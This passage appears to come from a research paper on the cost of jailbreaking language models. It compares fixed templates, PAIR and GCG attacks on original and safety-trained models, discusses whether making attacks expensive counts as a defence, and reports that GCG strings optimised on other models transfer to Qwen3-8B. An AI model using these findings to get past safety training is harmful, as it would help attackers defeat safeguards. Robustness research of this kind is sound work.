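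| Attack | Original: cost to break half | Original: success | Safety-trained: cost to break half | Safety-trained: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 21.2 | 86% | 24.5 | 83% |
| PAIR | 31.3 | 98% | 44.8 | 75% |
| GCG | never reached | 36% | 189.0 | 67% |

The safety training made PAIR need 43% more resources and the templates 16% more, but it made GCG more effective. GCG still needed by far the most resources to break the safety-trained model, and an attacker with limited resources would choose a template. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family increased the resources GCG needed twentyfold and those the templates needed less than threefold.

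Researchers disagree about whether it is enough for a defence to make attacks expensive. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that real attackers have budgets, so an imperfect defence can deter them if it makes attacks expensive enough. Howe and colleagues found that, for text classifiers, attackers gained more than defenders from doubling their computing power, which is a reason for caution about the second view.

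Using an attack also takes less effort than finding it, because others can copy a prompt that works. In *Risk Under Pressure*, GCG strings optimised on another model broke Qwen3-8B on 15% of requests, with a small fraction of the effort needed to attack it directly.
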